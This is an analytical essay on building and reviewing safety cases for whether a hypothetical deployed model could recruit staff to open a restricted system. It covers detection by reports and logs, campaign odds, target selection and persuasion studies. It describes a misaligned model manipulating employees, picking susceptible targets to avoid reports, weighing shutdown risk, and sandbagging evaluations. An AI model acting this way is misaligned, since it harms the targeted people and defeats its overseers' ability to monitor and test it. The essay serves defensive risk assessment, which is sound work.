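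Developers already treat such reports as a safeguard. A pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) lists ways for outside users to report problems alongside its automatic monitoring and what staff happen to notice during ordinary use.

A report from a target also shows reviewers where to look in the logs, which is otherwise the hardest part of using them. If an engineer complains that the assistant asked her for something improper, reviewers can open her chat history the same day. A complaint about a human recruiter may be one person's word against another's, but a hosted model's words are on record. The combination of a suspicious target and a complete log is probably an AI's biggest disadvantage compared with a spy.

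Detection through a target depends on the target becoming suspicious and then choosing to speak, and many don't. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the people who did research for the Russian think tank were real local staff who apparently had no idea whom they were working for, so they had nothing to report. Editors at roughly a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles by seven journalists invented by the Iranian campaign between July 2025 and October 2026.

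Other targets have reasons to stay quiet. The scammers in Cambodia told their targets to keep the conversations secret. Someone who has already bent a rule risks punishment by coming forward, and Schultz carried on even after signing a memorandum about his duty to report. A person who is fond of the assistant may not want it switched off. Belief can also lead someone to speak out, as when Blake Lemoine made public what LaMDA had said to him, thinking he was exposing an injustice.

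A target can also block a message without detecting anything. The Philadelphia police's system marked the false tip as spam, so it never reached a detective, and the police didn't know an AI had written to them until Anthropic told them. If Model M's first message to an engineer ends up in a junk folder, the approach fails, but nobody learns that the model is making approaches.

Refusals need to be counted carefully for the same reason as logs. If an engineer says no, the approach has failed without any safeguard, and the per-target success rate in the inability argument already includes that failure. If she also tells the security team and they shut the model down, her report protects the other thirty-nine people, and that protection should be counted in the control argument.

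### The 1% claim with somebody watching

The sample claim is based on the assumption that no safeguard stops the model, so logs don't change the result. With the invented figures, the ceiling for one person stays at 0.8% in the inside variant and 0.4% in the outside variant, whether the company reads every message or none.

A developer who wants credit for monitoring can make a second claim, that the probability stays below 1% with the safeguards working. Detection should then lower the probability of success by each route by a different amount. Suppose, again with invented figures, that monitoring and reports together stop 90% of successful cultivation, because it takes months. Suppose they also stop 50% of successes through promised payment and 20% of those through volunteers, who may act quickly and don't feel deceived. In the inside variant, the probabilities for cultivation, payment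 and volunteers fall from 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% to 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.4%, and the ceiling falls from 0.8% to 0.51%.

Monitoring could help most where the inability claim may fail. If months of remembered conversations raise cultivation to 0.4%, the ceiling without safeguards is 1.1% and the sample claim fails. If monitoring stops 90% of that cultivation, the second claim still holds at 0.54%. The developer should then say that it is relying on its reviewers. The second claim should state who keeps the log, whether anyone reads the full history of a relationship or only flagged messages, how soon they read it, and what happens when one of the forty people reports something.

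This is much harder to arrange in the outside variant, because the operator has the log and the target's employer gets the complaints. Unless the two organisations talk to each other, the employer may know that somebody is writing to its staff but not that it is a model, and the operator may have the whole exchange on file but no reason to read it.

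## Approaching many people at once

The sample claim covers all of Model M's approaches together, but the ceilings so far (0.8% in the inside variant and 0.4% in the outside variant) are for a single person. A human case officer has time to cultivate only a few people, while a model can write to all forty people around system R on the same day. An assessor therefore has to use the odds for one person to work out the odds for the whole campaign.

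### From one person to a thousand

Suppose each person the model approaches carries out the harmful act with probability p, and their decisions are independent. The probability that at least one of N people does it is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p = 0.1%, each person refuses with probability 99.9%. The probability that three people all refuse is 0.999³, or 99.7%, so the campaign succeeds 0.3% of the time. With a thousand people, the probability that all of them refuse drops to 37%, and the campaign succeeds 63% of the time. The value of p is illustrative, as are all other figures in this section that don't come from a named source.

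The figure of 0.1% is also the example pass mark that Dassanayake and colleagues give for direct tests of manipulation. A model could barely pass such a test and still be more likely than not to succeed at a company where a thousand people could each do the damage. They suggest that only a small fraction of a company's staff might compromise security for a great personal reward, but a model that can ask everybody needs only one such person.

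How much a model gains by approaching many people depends on how many could carry out the task. If only three people can open a system, writing to a million others doesn't help unless they can influence those three. A very large number of people could commit a crime like the London arson.

### When copies fail together

The 63% figure depends on the thousand decisions being independent, and they probably aren't. The same model makes every approach, so if its way of asking puts off one engineer, it may put off the rest.

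In an extreme case, there is a 90% chance that the model's approach works on nobody and a 10% chance that it works on 1% of people. The average success rate per person is still 0.1%, but the campaign now has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, however many people the model approaches.

| People approached | Independent decisions | Approach works on nobody 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
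| 40 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

So correlation protects a large target pool much more than a small one. It concentrates the recruits in fewer campaigns, so most campaigns recruit nobody and a few recruit about ten people. The average is one recruit per thousand people with or without correlation.

There is evidence that even different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that work with images and text were statistically equivalent to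 fewer than three independent voters.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm instead interviewed the quarter ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

Copies of a single model should be more alike than any of these. Still, answering questions and ranking CVs are very different from manipulation, and the targets in a campaign vary even if the copies are identical. A model could also change its approach after a few refusals, which would make later attempts less like earlier ones. An assessor can't assume that a thousand attempts are independent, but a developer who relies on correlation between them has to measure it.

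Correlation between people's decisions raises the risk when the harm needs more than one person. Suppose system R opens only when two of the forty agree. If each person decides independently and agrees with probability 0.1%, the probability that at least two agree is 0.08%. If the approach instead works on nobody 90% of the time and on 1% of people otherwise, that probability is 0.6%, about eight times higher, because whatever persuades one person probably persuades another. A two-person rule is a safeguard and belongs in the control argument, but a developer who multiplies two small probabilities will overstate how much it helps.

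### The race against the first report

More approaches also mean more people who might complain. Suppose that 2% of targets report the model and that the first report ends the campaign. If the model approaches people one at a time, each person does one of three things: complies (probability p), reports (probability q), or neither. People who do neither don't affect the outcome, so the campaign is decided by the first person who does one of the other two. The probability that this person complies is:

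P(success before a report) = p / (p + q) = 0.001 / 0.021 ≈ 5%

This limit applies however many people remain, so the model's odds are no better with a million people than with a thousand.

The model does better if it can approach many people before anyone acts on a report. The next table assumes that the model works through a pool of a thousand people in batches, and that the company stops it at the end of any batch in which someone reported it.

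| People approached before a report takes effect | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The speed of both the model and the company therefore matters a lot. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gives an idea of how quickly staff can report a threat. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who had a button for reporting suspicious messages. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of the fakes, while people such as shop staff, who mostly used one program, reported under 8%. About a tenth of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. By the study's estimate, if 100 people in a company received such an email, 8 to 25 would report it, and one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

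The employees fell for about 4% of the emails and reported about 9%. At those rates, the formula gives an attacker who works one person at a time roughly a 30% chance of succeeding before the first report. That is much higher than 5% because it is far easier to get someone to type a password into a fake page than to knowingly open a restricted system. The chance depends on the ratio of compliance to reporting, so an assessor needs both rates for the same request.

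A quick report is also no use unless somebody acts on it. About a third of the reports in the phishing study concerned emails that weren't malicious. If one engineer reports an odd message, a company may well hesitate to switch off an assistant that everyone uses.

Approaching people in parallel helps most when the whole approach fits into the response delay. A one-off request might fit, but six months of cultivation won't unless none of the targets becomes suspicious along the way. An AI grooming a thousand employees at once therefore has much less of an advantage than people tend to imagine. However, friendly messages in the first few months may give nobody anything to report, so a developer shouldn't assume that staff would raise the alarm during that time.

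### Finding the few who would agree

An average compliance probability of 0.1% can hide large differences between people. Suppose 1% of people are susceptible and would each comply with probability 10%, while everyone else always refuses. The average is still 0.1%, and a group of a thousand would include about ten susceptible people.

A model that picks ten people at random succeeds 1% of the time. If it can identify the ten susceptible people, it succeeds 65% of the time, slightly more often than if it wrote to all thousand under the earlier assumptions. It also attracts far fewer complaints, so reporting gives much less protection. If the model approaches people one by one, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it and ending the campaign, it succeeds 60% of the time with the ten susceptible people, compared with 5% if it works through all thousand.

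Criminals also have to choose whom to spend time on. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines why scammers who email people offering a share of a West African fortune don't tell a more believable story, given that most people find the emails ridiculous.

In Herley's model, a fraction d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain G. An attack on anyone else loses its cost, C. Attacking everybody pays only if:

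d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of the people a scammer pursues would pay, the scammer profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times what each failure loses. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but every reply leads to a long exchange, and the scammer wastes that effort if the person backs out when asked for money. An absurd story discourages people who would back out later from replying at all.

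Herley also shows how hard selection becomes when viable targets are rare. A tenfold drop in their share of the population can reduce the number of victims an attacker finds a thousandfold, because he has to target only the most likely prospects. He needs past successes to learn how to recognise those prospects, and he can't have past successes without first finding victims.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails succeed to support his explanation. Perhaps beginners who lack the means for anything better send the Nigerian ones and mostly fail. The inequality holds either way, because it depends only on the costs and gains.

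Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that scams are limited by the labour of persuading people, not by the number who reply. If a chatbot can do that labour, one criminal can run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. The criminal then has no reason to scare off doubtful people, and a subtler story can catch some who would have laughed at the old one. In Herley's terms, when C, the cost of each attack, is close to zero, attacking everyone is profitable as long as anyone is viable. This change hadn't fully happened by 2025, when scam compounds still found forced labour cheaper than AI.

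For a misaligned model, the main risk of approaching people may be exposure. Suppose each approach to the wrong person has a 2% chance of getting the model shut down, and the model would lose as much from a shutdown as it would gain from success. Then the expected loss from approaching the wrong person (C) is 2% of the gain from success (G), and an approach is worthwhile only if the person has about a 2% or greater chance of being viable. A susceptible person with a 10% chance would be worth approaching, but an average person with a 0.1% chance would not. A cautious model might therefore write to very few people, even though sending messages takes it almost no effort.

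A developer can't use that caution in an inability argument, and a model that its developer is about to retire may have little reason to be cautious.

### Can a model tell who is susceptible?

Models are already good at gathering facts about people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), an automated tool researched its targets and built accurate profiles in 88% of cases. Its tailored emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails written by human experts, while a control email got 12%. The study had only 101 participants across four groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An accurate profile covers where somebody works and what interests them, which is easier to find out than whether they would betray their employer.

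Crude markers such as age can mislead an attacker choosing targets. Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and compromised 11% of them, which suggests targeting older people. But in the company that sent fake phishing emails to its own staff, employees over 60 were among the hardest to fool, and 18- and 19-year-olds were the easiest.

Past behaviour is a better guide. In that company, 896 people fell for at least two of the eight emails. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each one, about 600 would have fallen for two or more. Part of the gap arose because the experiment put warnings on the emails for only some employees, but some people do seem easier to fool than others. Even so, people differ far less than in the example where 1% of them carry all the risk.

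An AI system can also come to select its targets without planning to. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Williams and others in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings but behaved properly with everyone else. Those models only had to work out who would give a thumbs-up, but they did so from the conversation alone. An office assistant has far more material, including months of complaints about workload, pay and managers, so it is in a much better position to choose targets than Herley's scammer, who has to start with strangers.

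Selection matters less when there are only forty people, because the model can approach all of them. Knowing exactly who is susceptible wouldn't raise the 3.9% chance of success from the first table. It would only help the model avoid being reported. If a 2% reporting rate lowers that chance to 2.7% for a model that approaches the forty one by one, perfect selection would bring it back to almost 3.9%.

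### What large campaigns have achieved

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on influence campaigns run mostly by AI agents. According to a reprint of its story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and in most cases switched off their safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with political posts. US officials said this was one of the first times agents based on such models had handled every stage of a campaign. The Times traced the campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian states and to two private Israeli companies, and described them as crude.

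The Iranian accounts seem to be the network Meta removed in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers. The operators posed as ordinary Americans and posted anti-Republican memes. Axios mentions AI only as a tool for making some of the content, so it's unclear how much the agents did without help.

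The operators also wrote directly to well-known politicians and news outlets, proposing to work together, and a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these attempts worked. Following a meme account takes one tap and carries no risk, but the operators' large audience didn't help once they wanted specific people to do something. Nobody has published how many messages they sent, so these failures don't establish a success rate, but they bear more directly on the sample claim than the follower count does.

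A headline figure can overstate N, as the case of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, shows. Its co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents' comments weren't very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation. IntelEye says that the project was defensive research and that it doesn't run influence campaigns.

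Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found that every covert influence network it covers used generative AI, and that several operators were experimenting with automating both the production and distribution of content. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

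Phishing shows a similar pattern. According to a summary by the security company Mimecast, the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon found that the amount of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, with no measurable rise so far in how often phishing succeeds against organisations. In simulated attacks, the median click rate was 1.4% by email and 2% by phone, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. So attackers have used AI more to raise the number of people they approach (N) than the chance of success with each one (p). The 54% click rate for tailored emails suggests that AI could raise p too, by tailoring messages to each target.

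Running many accounts also creates a pattern that a single conversation doesn't. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found over a thousand Twitter accounts that posted text from ChatGPT. Software that judges text couldn't tell these accounts from human ones, but their coordination revealed them, according to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Meta told Canadian members of parliament that it had found over 99% of the fake accounts it disabled in one year before any user reported them, and many within minutes of their creation, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. That percentage excludes the accounts Meta never found. It is also weak evidence about the inside variant, because there the company expects to see forty people talking to the same assistant.

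### The projection of hundreds of recruits in parallel

*The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, makes the much bolder claim that an AI could handle "dozens or hundreds of potential recruitments in parallel", limited only by computing power. It urges US intelligence agencies to adopt the technology before their rivals do.

The paper draws on published sources and workshops with intelligence and industry experts, and it makes no measurements. Its opening scene, in which an AI finds and courts a foreign researcher in 2028, is fiction written by a language model. The paper also contradicts itself by saying elsewhere that persuading someone to betray their country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform".

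The projection is right that a model could hold hundreds of friendly conversations at once, since chatbots already hold huge numbers of conversations simultaneously. Nobody knows how many of them would end in a recruitment. In the opening scene, a human officer takes over as soon as the researcher shows interest, and the officer can still manage only a few people. A misaligned model would have no officer to hand over to, so it would have to do the hardest part itself, but it wouldn't be limited to the few people an officer can manage.

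An assessor can use the paper as a reason to consider large values of N. It provides no evidence about p.

### When people write first

In the calculations so far, the model approaches people first. In practice, users start most conversations with an assistant, and hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week because they want something from it.

This makes Herley's cost of a failed attempt very low. A useless walk-in takes up an intelligence officer's time, but an assistant talks to all its users anyway. A user who came for help with a spreadsheet and never shows any interest in helping the assistant adds no extra work, and has received no unsolicited message to report.

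If one user in a million would do something seriously harmful because an assistant asked, 100 million users would include a hundred such people. All hundred could carry out a harm that any adult is capable of, but only forty people can open system R, and a random hundred users almost certainly include none of them.

Some of the forty may nevertheless use a public version of Model M at home. The outside variant assumes the model is a stranger to them, which would be wrong for anyone who already asks it for advice. The model would still have to learn where they work, but people often mention their jobs. A developer who wants the lower ceiling of the outside variant should check whether the same model also serves the public and whether it remembers those conversations.

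### The 1% claim with forty people to try

As with the routes, adding the probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one person agrees, even if people's decisions are correlated. For forty people at 0.8% each, that limit is 32%.

| Variant | Ceiling for one person | Ceiling for all forty | If each person is at the ceiling and decides independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.8% | 32% | 27% |
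| Outside | 0.4% | 16% | 15% |

The argument therefore no longer supports the sample claim in either variant. Model M's true success rate may still be below 1%, because the ceilings may be far above the true values. To keep the total ceiling below 1% for forty people, the developer would need an average ceiling below 0.025% per person, or one in 4,000. The ceiling for full cultivation alone is 0.1%, which is four times too high, so closing the paid and volunteer routes completely would not be enough.

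Only an almost perfect correlation between people's responses could make the claim hold. If the model's approach works on nobody 90% of the time and on 8% of people the rest of the time, the average success rate is still 0.8%, but the campaign succeeds nearly 10% of the time. The developer would have to show that the approach has less than about a 1% chance of working on even one person.

Reports from staff count toward the second claim, which includes safeguards, but they help less than one might hope. If 2% of targets report the model and the first report stops it, a model that approaches the forty targets one by one succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 27% without reports. At the same success rate per target, almost four in five targets would have to report the model to bring its overall chance of success below 1%.

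Shrinking the target pool works better. If only one person could open system R, the ceiling in the inside variant would be 0.8% again. With two people it would be 1.6%, which is too high, although two would be acceptable in the outside variant if the total stays at 0.8%. The company could also keep the model from talking to most of the forty, as long as the model can't reach them through colleagues.

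The developer has a further problem if it sells Model M to many companies. Suppose a hundred of them each have a safety case that correctly puts the risk just under 1%. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that the model succeeds in at least one company is about 63%. If all the copies succeed or fail together, the probability stays near 1%, but a success in one company probably means a success in all of them. The sample claim covers one company's system, so the developer needs a separate claim for all its customers together.

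## Testing a model without assuming it recruits as humans do

The ceilings of 32% and 16% for the forty people around system R come from invented figures. To support the sample claim, the developer of Model M has to replace those figures with measurements. The developer can test the model on each recruitment stage separately, or let the model try to get people to do something and count how many do it.

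### Testing one stage at a time

Stage tests cost little because nobody has to recruit participants. Evaluators can check whether the model picks out the right people from a set of made-up staff profiles, or have a second model play an employee and grade the conversation. The developer can repeat the tests on every new version and tell from a low score which ability is weak.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) ranks five kinds of influence test by cost. The cheapest tests only check whether a model refuses to influence people. Conversations with simulated users cost a little more. The other three kinds, in rising order of cost, are expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with human participants. Gausen, who works at AISI, says that evaluators mostly use the two cheapest kinds. These can show that a model writes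 persuasive arguments, but not whether the arguments influence real people.

How manipulative a model's messages look is also a poor predictor of their effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use manipulative tactics. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies in that condition contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the model was often equally effective in both conditions at changing what people believed or did.

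A test of one recruitment stage also misses cases where a model gains someone's help without going through that stage. LaMDA would probably have scored close to zero at spotting and assessing people in 2022, but Blake Lemoine still acted on its behalf. A low score is still useful as a baseline, because if a later version suddenly scores higher, the developer can see that its older evidence may no longer apply.

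### Counting only what people do

In an end-to-end test, evaluators give the model the goal of getting a person to do something, let it choose its method, and record whether the person does it. If the person does, the attempt counts as a success, whether the model spent weeks cultivating them, promised a reward or simply asked. A direct inability argument requires this evidence.

The test needs human participants, enough time for the model to influence them, and a harmless stand-in for the harmful act. The stand-in is the hardest to get right. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented charities, investment funds and food supplements. They also told participants not to leave the browser window, to keep them from looking up the charities.

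An engineer who opens system R may lose her job, while a participant who signs a petition as a stand-in for that act risks very little. If the stand-in is too easy, the model will often succeed, and the result will be weak evidence about system R. Participants who can tell that the test is an exercise may also agree to something they would refuse at work.

An employer could make the test closer to the real decision by asking staff to consent to unannounced security tests and adding a dummy restricted system to its real ones, so that engineers have an actual rule to break. Evaluators would also need a comparison group that the model doesn't approach, because people sometimes open systems for ordinary reasons.

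### How many participants a test needs

The calculation that showed how little one refusal proves also gives the size of a test. To show with 99% confidence that the per-target success rate is below p, evaluators need n participants and no successes, where:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

| What the developer wants to show | Per-target rate it must stay below | Participants needed, with no successes |
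|---|---|---|
| The model passes a 0.1% test | 0.1% | About 4,600 |
| A campaign against 40 people succeeds less than 1% of the time | 0.025% | About 18,300 |
| A campaign against 1,000 people succeeds less than 1% of the time | 0.001% | About 458,000 |

A single success raises the first requirement from about 4,600 participants to about 6,600.

The two campaign figures mean running 458 complete campaigns, with either 40 or 1,000 people in each. Evaluators should start the model afresh for each campaign. If it uses the same bad approach throughout the test, thousands of refusals may show only that this one approach doesn't work.

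Small tests can be misleading. If a model recruits 0.1% of the people it targets, a test with 100 participants will show no successes 90% of the time, but the model has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one of a thousand targets. If all 100 participants refuse, the test rules out only success rates above 4.5%, with 99% confidence.

Small tests are much better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. If the true rate were 0.025%, two or more successes among 100 participants would occur only about 0.03% of the time. A developer who sees two successes should give up the claim, provided the stand-in was realistic.

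Finding 18,300 people who resemble the forty engineers is much harder than paying them, and the developer may have to do it again for the next version. At £12 an hour, a typical rate for online studies, paying them each to talk to the model for 15 minutes would cost about £55,000. Paying them for ten minutes on each of 125 working days would cost about £4.6 million, which a large AI company could afford.

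Direct testing can therefore support a claim that fewer than one in a thousand people of a given kind will take a given action after a given amount of contact. With a great deal of effort, it might support the rate of 0.025% per person that forty targets require. In practice, it can't support an overall limit of 1% for a thousand targets.

### What the large human studies measured

Researchers have already run persuasion experiments on this scale. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a joint project with AISI involving nearly 77,000 people in the UK. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, it covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Gausen puts the effect of the strongest models at 12 to 16 percentage points. However, the experiments measured political attitudes, while an inability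 argument is about what people do.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. After talking to an AI for an average of seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, those whom the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted to an AI about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

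The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. A prompt that made the model rely on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures. A developer who tunes a model to change attitudes and then tests whether it can get people to act may therefore underestimate its ability to do so.

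The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting supporters to act is more like finding volunteers than winning over reluctant targets. If any of the forty sympathise with Model M, a test on a random sample of the public could miss the people most likely to help it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people, including world champion debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. A developer can no longer assume that a model is less persuasive than a trained human, at least in short written conversations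 with strangers.

| Study | People | What it measured | Contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | Beliefs, and small commitments such as a petition or donation | At least five exchanges |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on political action | 14,779 | Attitudes, real petition signatures, donations | 7 minutes on average |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on experts, first three experiments | 4,055 | Attitudes | About 14 minutes |
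| Hackenburg and colleagues on experts, fourth experiment | 2,888 | Donations from a £1 bonus | About 10 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Liking and attachment | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Trust, and installing an app | Seven days |

The studies with short contact had large samples, but the only study that tested people's actions after a week of contact had 22 participants. No participant in these studies had to break an employer's rule.

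Participants did have a reason to resist in another set of AISI experiments. Gausen describes deception games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if the partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting that information. Losing a game is much less serious than losing a job, but the games are closer to the sample claim than a donation to charity is.

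The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the experiments with experts, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Fading helps the developer if a long time passes between the persuasion and the act, but the effect doesn't need to last if the model makes its request in the same conversation.

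### What the companies' own thresholds cover

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it under misuse, separately from misalignment. A model that got one engineer to open one system wouldn't have systematically changed anyone's beliefs, so it could fall short of this threshold and still make the sample claim false.

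Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets two requirements for Tier 2, the second of its two tiers. A model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and it must be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Those requirements make sense for influence campaigns, but they assume something like human cultivation. A model that doesn't meet them might still get what it wants through volunteers or a promised fee, so an assessor can't use them to rule this out.

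Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked much of its training against harmful requests. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media and overcome bans and rate limits. Its median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, both in the Tier 2 range. Claude Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26.

Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate levels of ability, and because the people it was trying to influence were simulated by Claude. The same caution makes sense for a low score, since a model that fails to manipulate simulated people may still be able to manipulate real ones.

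### What a model needs before its failure counts

A failed attempt supports an inability claim only if the model had everything in the test that it could have in use. For Model M, that means at least the following:

- It should have the same memory, including its notes and any company records it can search, and enough time to make use of them.
- It should have the same accounts, under the same names, and be able to open new ones if the deployment allows that.
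- It should have whatever money it can spend or request. If it has none, it should still be free to promise payment, since empty promises have worked for human recruiters.
- It should have as many attempts as it would have in use, with freedom to change its approach after a refusal and to return to the same person.
- It should be able to write messages as long and as quickly as it normally can.

In one comparison, expert debaters still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI after coaching. The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words a message and added a 92-second delay. Evaluators who impose a word limit to make conversations look natural could therefore make a model seem much weaker than it is.

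Testing also has to remove or bypass the model's trained refusals. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. The models differed in willingness, and the refusals are no evidence that GPT and Claude would argue badly. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained only to follow instructions, training the model further to manipulate, or using prompts that get around its refusals.

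### When a model fails on purpose

A misaligned model may deliberately do badly in a test because it expects a good result to bring new restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Adding participants doesn't solve the problem, because a model that holds back throughout would produce only failures, whether 4,600 or 458,000 of them.

Even a small chance of sandbagging can defeat the sample claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that Model M held back, and that a model hiding its ability would succeed with the forty people 27% of the time. The chance of success is then 5% × 27% = 1.35%, which is over the 1% limit even if the model is otherwise harmless.

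Dassanayake and colleagues recommend varying the setting and the signs of monitoring to see whether the model's performance suddenly improves. Evaluators can also add random noise to the model's internal parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests the model had been suppressing an ability. Repeating a trial with thousands of people at several noise levels would be very expensive, so developers will probably have to use this method on the cheaper stage tests.

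Recognising a test is a separate problem from sandbagging, since a model can notice the test and still do its best. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but didn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. These audits covered general conduct, so the rate in a manipulation test could be quite different.

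Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A developer shouldn't rely only on the written reasoning to show that a model tried its best.

A trial with real people may be harder for the model to recognise than one with simulated people, though participants would reveal it if they mentioned being paid for a study. Using the employer's own staff and a dummy system would also make the trial harder to recognise.

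### Reviewing the evidence for Model M

In a hypothetical case, the developer submits three pieces of evidence. In tests with simulated staff, Model M was poor at planning over several weeks. In a human trial, 5,000 paid participants each had one 15-minute conversation with the model, and none opened a dummy system they had been told to keep closed. The operator also confirms that the model cannot make or start a payment.

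At most, the planning result limits full cultivation, which was already the smallest part of the ceiling. The human trial is much stronger evidence. With no successes among 5,000 people, the per-target rate is below 0.092% with 99% confidence, which meets the 0.1% pass mark. But for forty people the ceiling is 40 × 0.092%, or about 3.7%, so the evidence doesn't support a 1% limit even if the reviewer accepts everything about the trial.

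The reviewer should then compare the trial with the deployment. In use, Model M can keep notes, search the web and talk to the same engineer for six months. In the trial it could do none of this, and it had only one chance with each person. The developer also tested the ordinary version of the model, so some of the failures may be refusals.

The trial's participants had no job to lose, which probably made them easier to persuade than the engineers. But they also had no time to grow attached to the model and no earlier help to repay, which may have made them harder to persuade. Nobody checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The trial also left out the contractor or help desk worker who might be able to get into system R.

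The reviewer can learn very little from the trial about the inside variant, because those forty people work with the model every day. The trial is closer to the outside variant, where the targets have not dealt with the model before. It may overstate the risk there in one respect, since the participants had agreed to talk and many real targets would ignore the first message.

The reviewer should reject the claim as written. If the trial were repeated without refusals and with checks for sandbagging, it would support a narrower claim about single short conversations. The developer could lower the ceiling to 0.92% by cutting the number of people who can open system R from forty to ten. To cover six months of daily use, it would need a much longer trial with people who have real rules to follow. Otherwise it should argue that its safeguards would stop the model, instead of relying on the model's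 inability.

Any claim that the reviewer does accept should list the changes that reopen it:

| Change | Why the old evidence no longer covers it | What the developer should redo |
|---|---|---|
| The operator adds a payment tool, or lets the model draft orders for approval | The model can now pay people | Human trial with a realistic budget |
| Notes last longer, copies share them, or the model can search staff email | The model knows more about each person | Longer human trial with the same records |
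| The model can start conversations or open accounts | It can make more approaches, possibly under other names | Human trial with those powers |
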